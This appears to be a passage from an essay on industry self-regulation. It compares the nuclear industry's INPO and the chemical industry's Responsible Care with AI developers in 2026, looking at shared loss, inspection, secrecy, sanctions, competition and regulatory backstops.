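If a utility still refuses to improve, INPO can turn to the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

### Hostages of each other

Rees based his account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) on more than 100 interviews. His main argument, reflected in the title, is that each nuclear company's future depends on its least careful competitor, because another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and politicians against nuclear power as a whole.

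Suppose there are 50 operators, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and that any accident would cost every operator $1 billion. Each operator can expect to lose about $50 million a year, but only $1 million of that comes from its own plants. With n equally risky operators, the share of the danger that comes from others is

(n − 1)/n,

or 98% in this case. Each operator therefore has a strong reason to want the others inspected.

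But an operator has much less reason to be careful itself. If it doubles its own risk by cutting corners, it adds $1 million to its expected loss and $49 million to everyone else's, so it still gains if cutting corners saves it $10 million. The risk of losing its own plant makes carelessness less tempting, but shared loss alone does not prevent it. Shared loss explains why operators agreed to create INPO, but they obey it because of the inspections, ratings and insurance.

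### INPO's record and its secrecy

Camacho says the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO was founded. He also cites 1998 MIT research that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, which means much of what INPO asks for also makes business sense.

INPO's effect on safety is harder to prove than Responsible Care's failure to improve it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves few non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The lack of a disaster is partly luck. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, despite years of oversight by both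 INPO and the NRC.

INPO does not publish its inspection reports or ratings, so people who live near a plant cannot find out whether other operators consider it badly run. Critics object that the public bears the risk but has to take the industry's word that the plants are safe. Critical Mass, a campaign group, sued to obtain INPO reports held by the NRC. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material.

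INPO's defenders argue that plant staff admit mistakes more readily if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to notice if INPO becomes too lenient. Economists discovered Responsible Care's weak results only because the law made every factory publish its emissions. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish regular data on how dangerous their models are, so a similar failure among them could go unnoticed for years.

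### How AI developers compare

King and Lenox thought INPO might have succeeded because it involved fewer companies, faced less economic competition and had the NRC behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure, evaluate them impartially and have a forum for revising the rules.

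| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | Reputation | Reputation and joint insurance | Reputation, but no joint insurance |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Teams that include staff from other plants | Outside evaluators, on terms that vary by company |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association never used | Embarrassment, insurance costs and referral to the NRC | None from a common body |
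| Direct competition | Many rival manufacturers | Little at first, because most utilities had local monopolies | Intense |
| Regulator in reserve | Regulators did not enforce the codes | The NRC can shut a plant | State laws and unpredictable federal intervention |

AI developers share some of each other's losses. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, and Anthropic has given its investors a similar warning. But an AI company can also gain from a rival's accident because customers can switch within days, whereas a household near Three Mile Island could not easily buy its electricity from a different utility.

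Trout proposes strengthening the shared interest by having a single specialised insurer cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the major developers would own it together. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect its members. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research. He does not expect developers to create such an insurer unless the government requires them to buy this kind of cover.

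INPO's inspections would be hard to copy in AI. Utilities can send engineers into each other's plants without giving away much of commercial value, but OpenAI could hardly let Google's researchers examine its training methods. AI developers therefore need independent inspectors, and the evaluators embedded at Anthropic come closest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also proposed a standards body. But nobody yet agrees on what a safe AI developer looks like, which would make any inspector's job harder. In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that even dangerous cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. The framework would leave a government centre to develop these methods later, together with the companies it would be evaluating.

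AI developers have not given any common body the power to punish them. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties a trade association can impose on its members, which is one reason Responsible Care lacked strong penalties. INPO largely avoided this problem because insurers and the NRC could impose the serious penalties.

AI companies differ most from the early nuclear operators in how directly they compete. In 1979, most American utilities had no rivals in their own areas and could recover the cost of safety work through regulated prices. Many nuclear plants have sold power in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and INPO has survived, so weak competition may matter more for starting such a body, which the AI industry has yet to do, than for keeping it going.

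Researchers disagree about how much rivalry matters. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that industry groups can improve safety, and see a similar role for AI groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and that competition between AI companies is even stronger. Both can be right, because companies may share lessons about hazards they all want to avoid and still conceal a fault that could cost them sales.

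INPO itself now has trouble recruiting new companies. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that such companies question anything that doesn't directly contribute to profits, and that they have not yet seen how INPO's methods improve reliability. If start-ups hesitate to join a body with a record of more than 40 years, a new AI developer trying to catch up is unlikely to volunteer for an untested one.

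AI developers have come closest to meeting the condition that a regulator can step in if self-regulation fails. In August 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on safety frameworks. It also wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A government that can block a release has more power over a developer than Responsible Care had over a chemical company. But unspecified criteria give developers little guidance on how to avoid being blocked, so they encourage good safety practice less than the NRC's published rules do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, found researchers fairly optimistic that AI regulation could build on frameworks from nuclear power and other risky industries. It also listed differences that would make this harder,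 including the difficulty of seeing why an AI model behaves as it does.

The government can also weaken the regulator because self-regulation appears to be working. The NRC now plans to inspect nuclear plants less often, and Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If King and Lenox are right about why INPO succeeded, fewer government inspections could gradually remove one of the reasons operators take INPO seriously.
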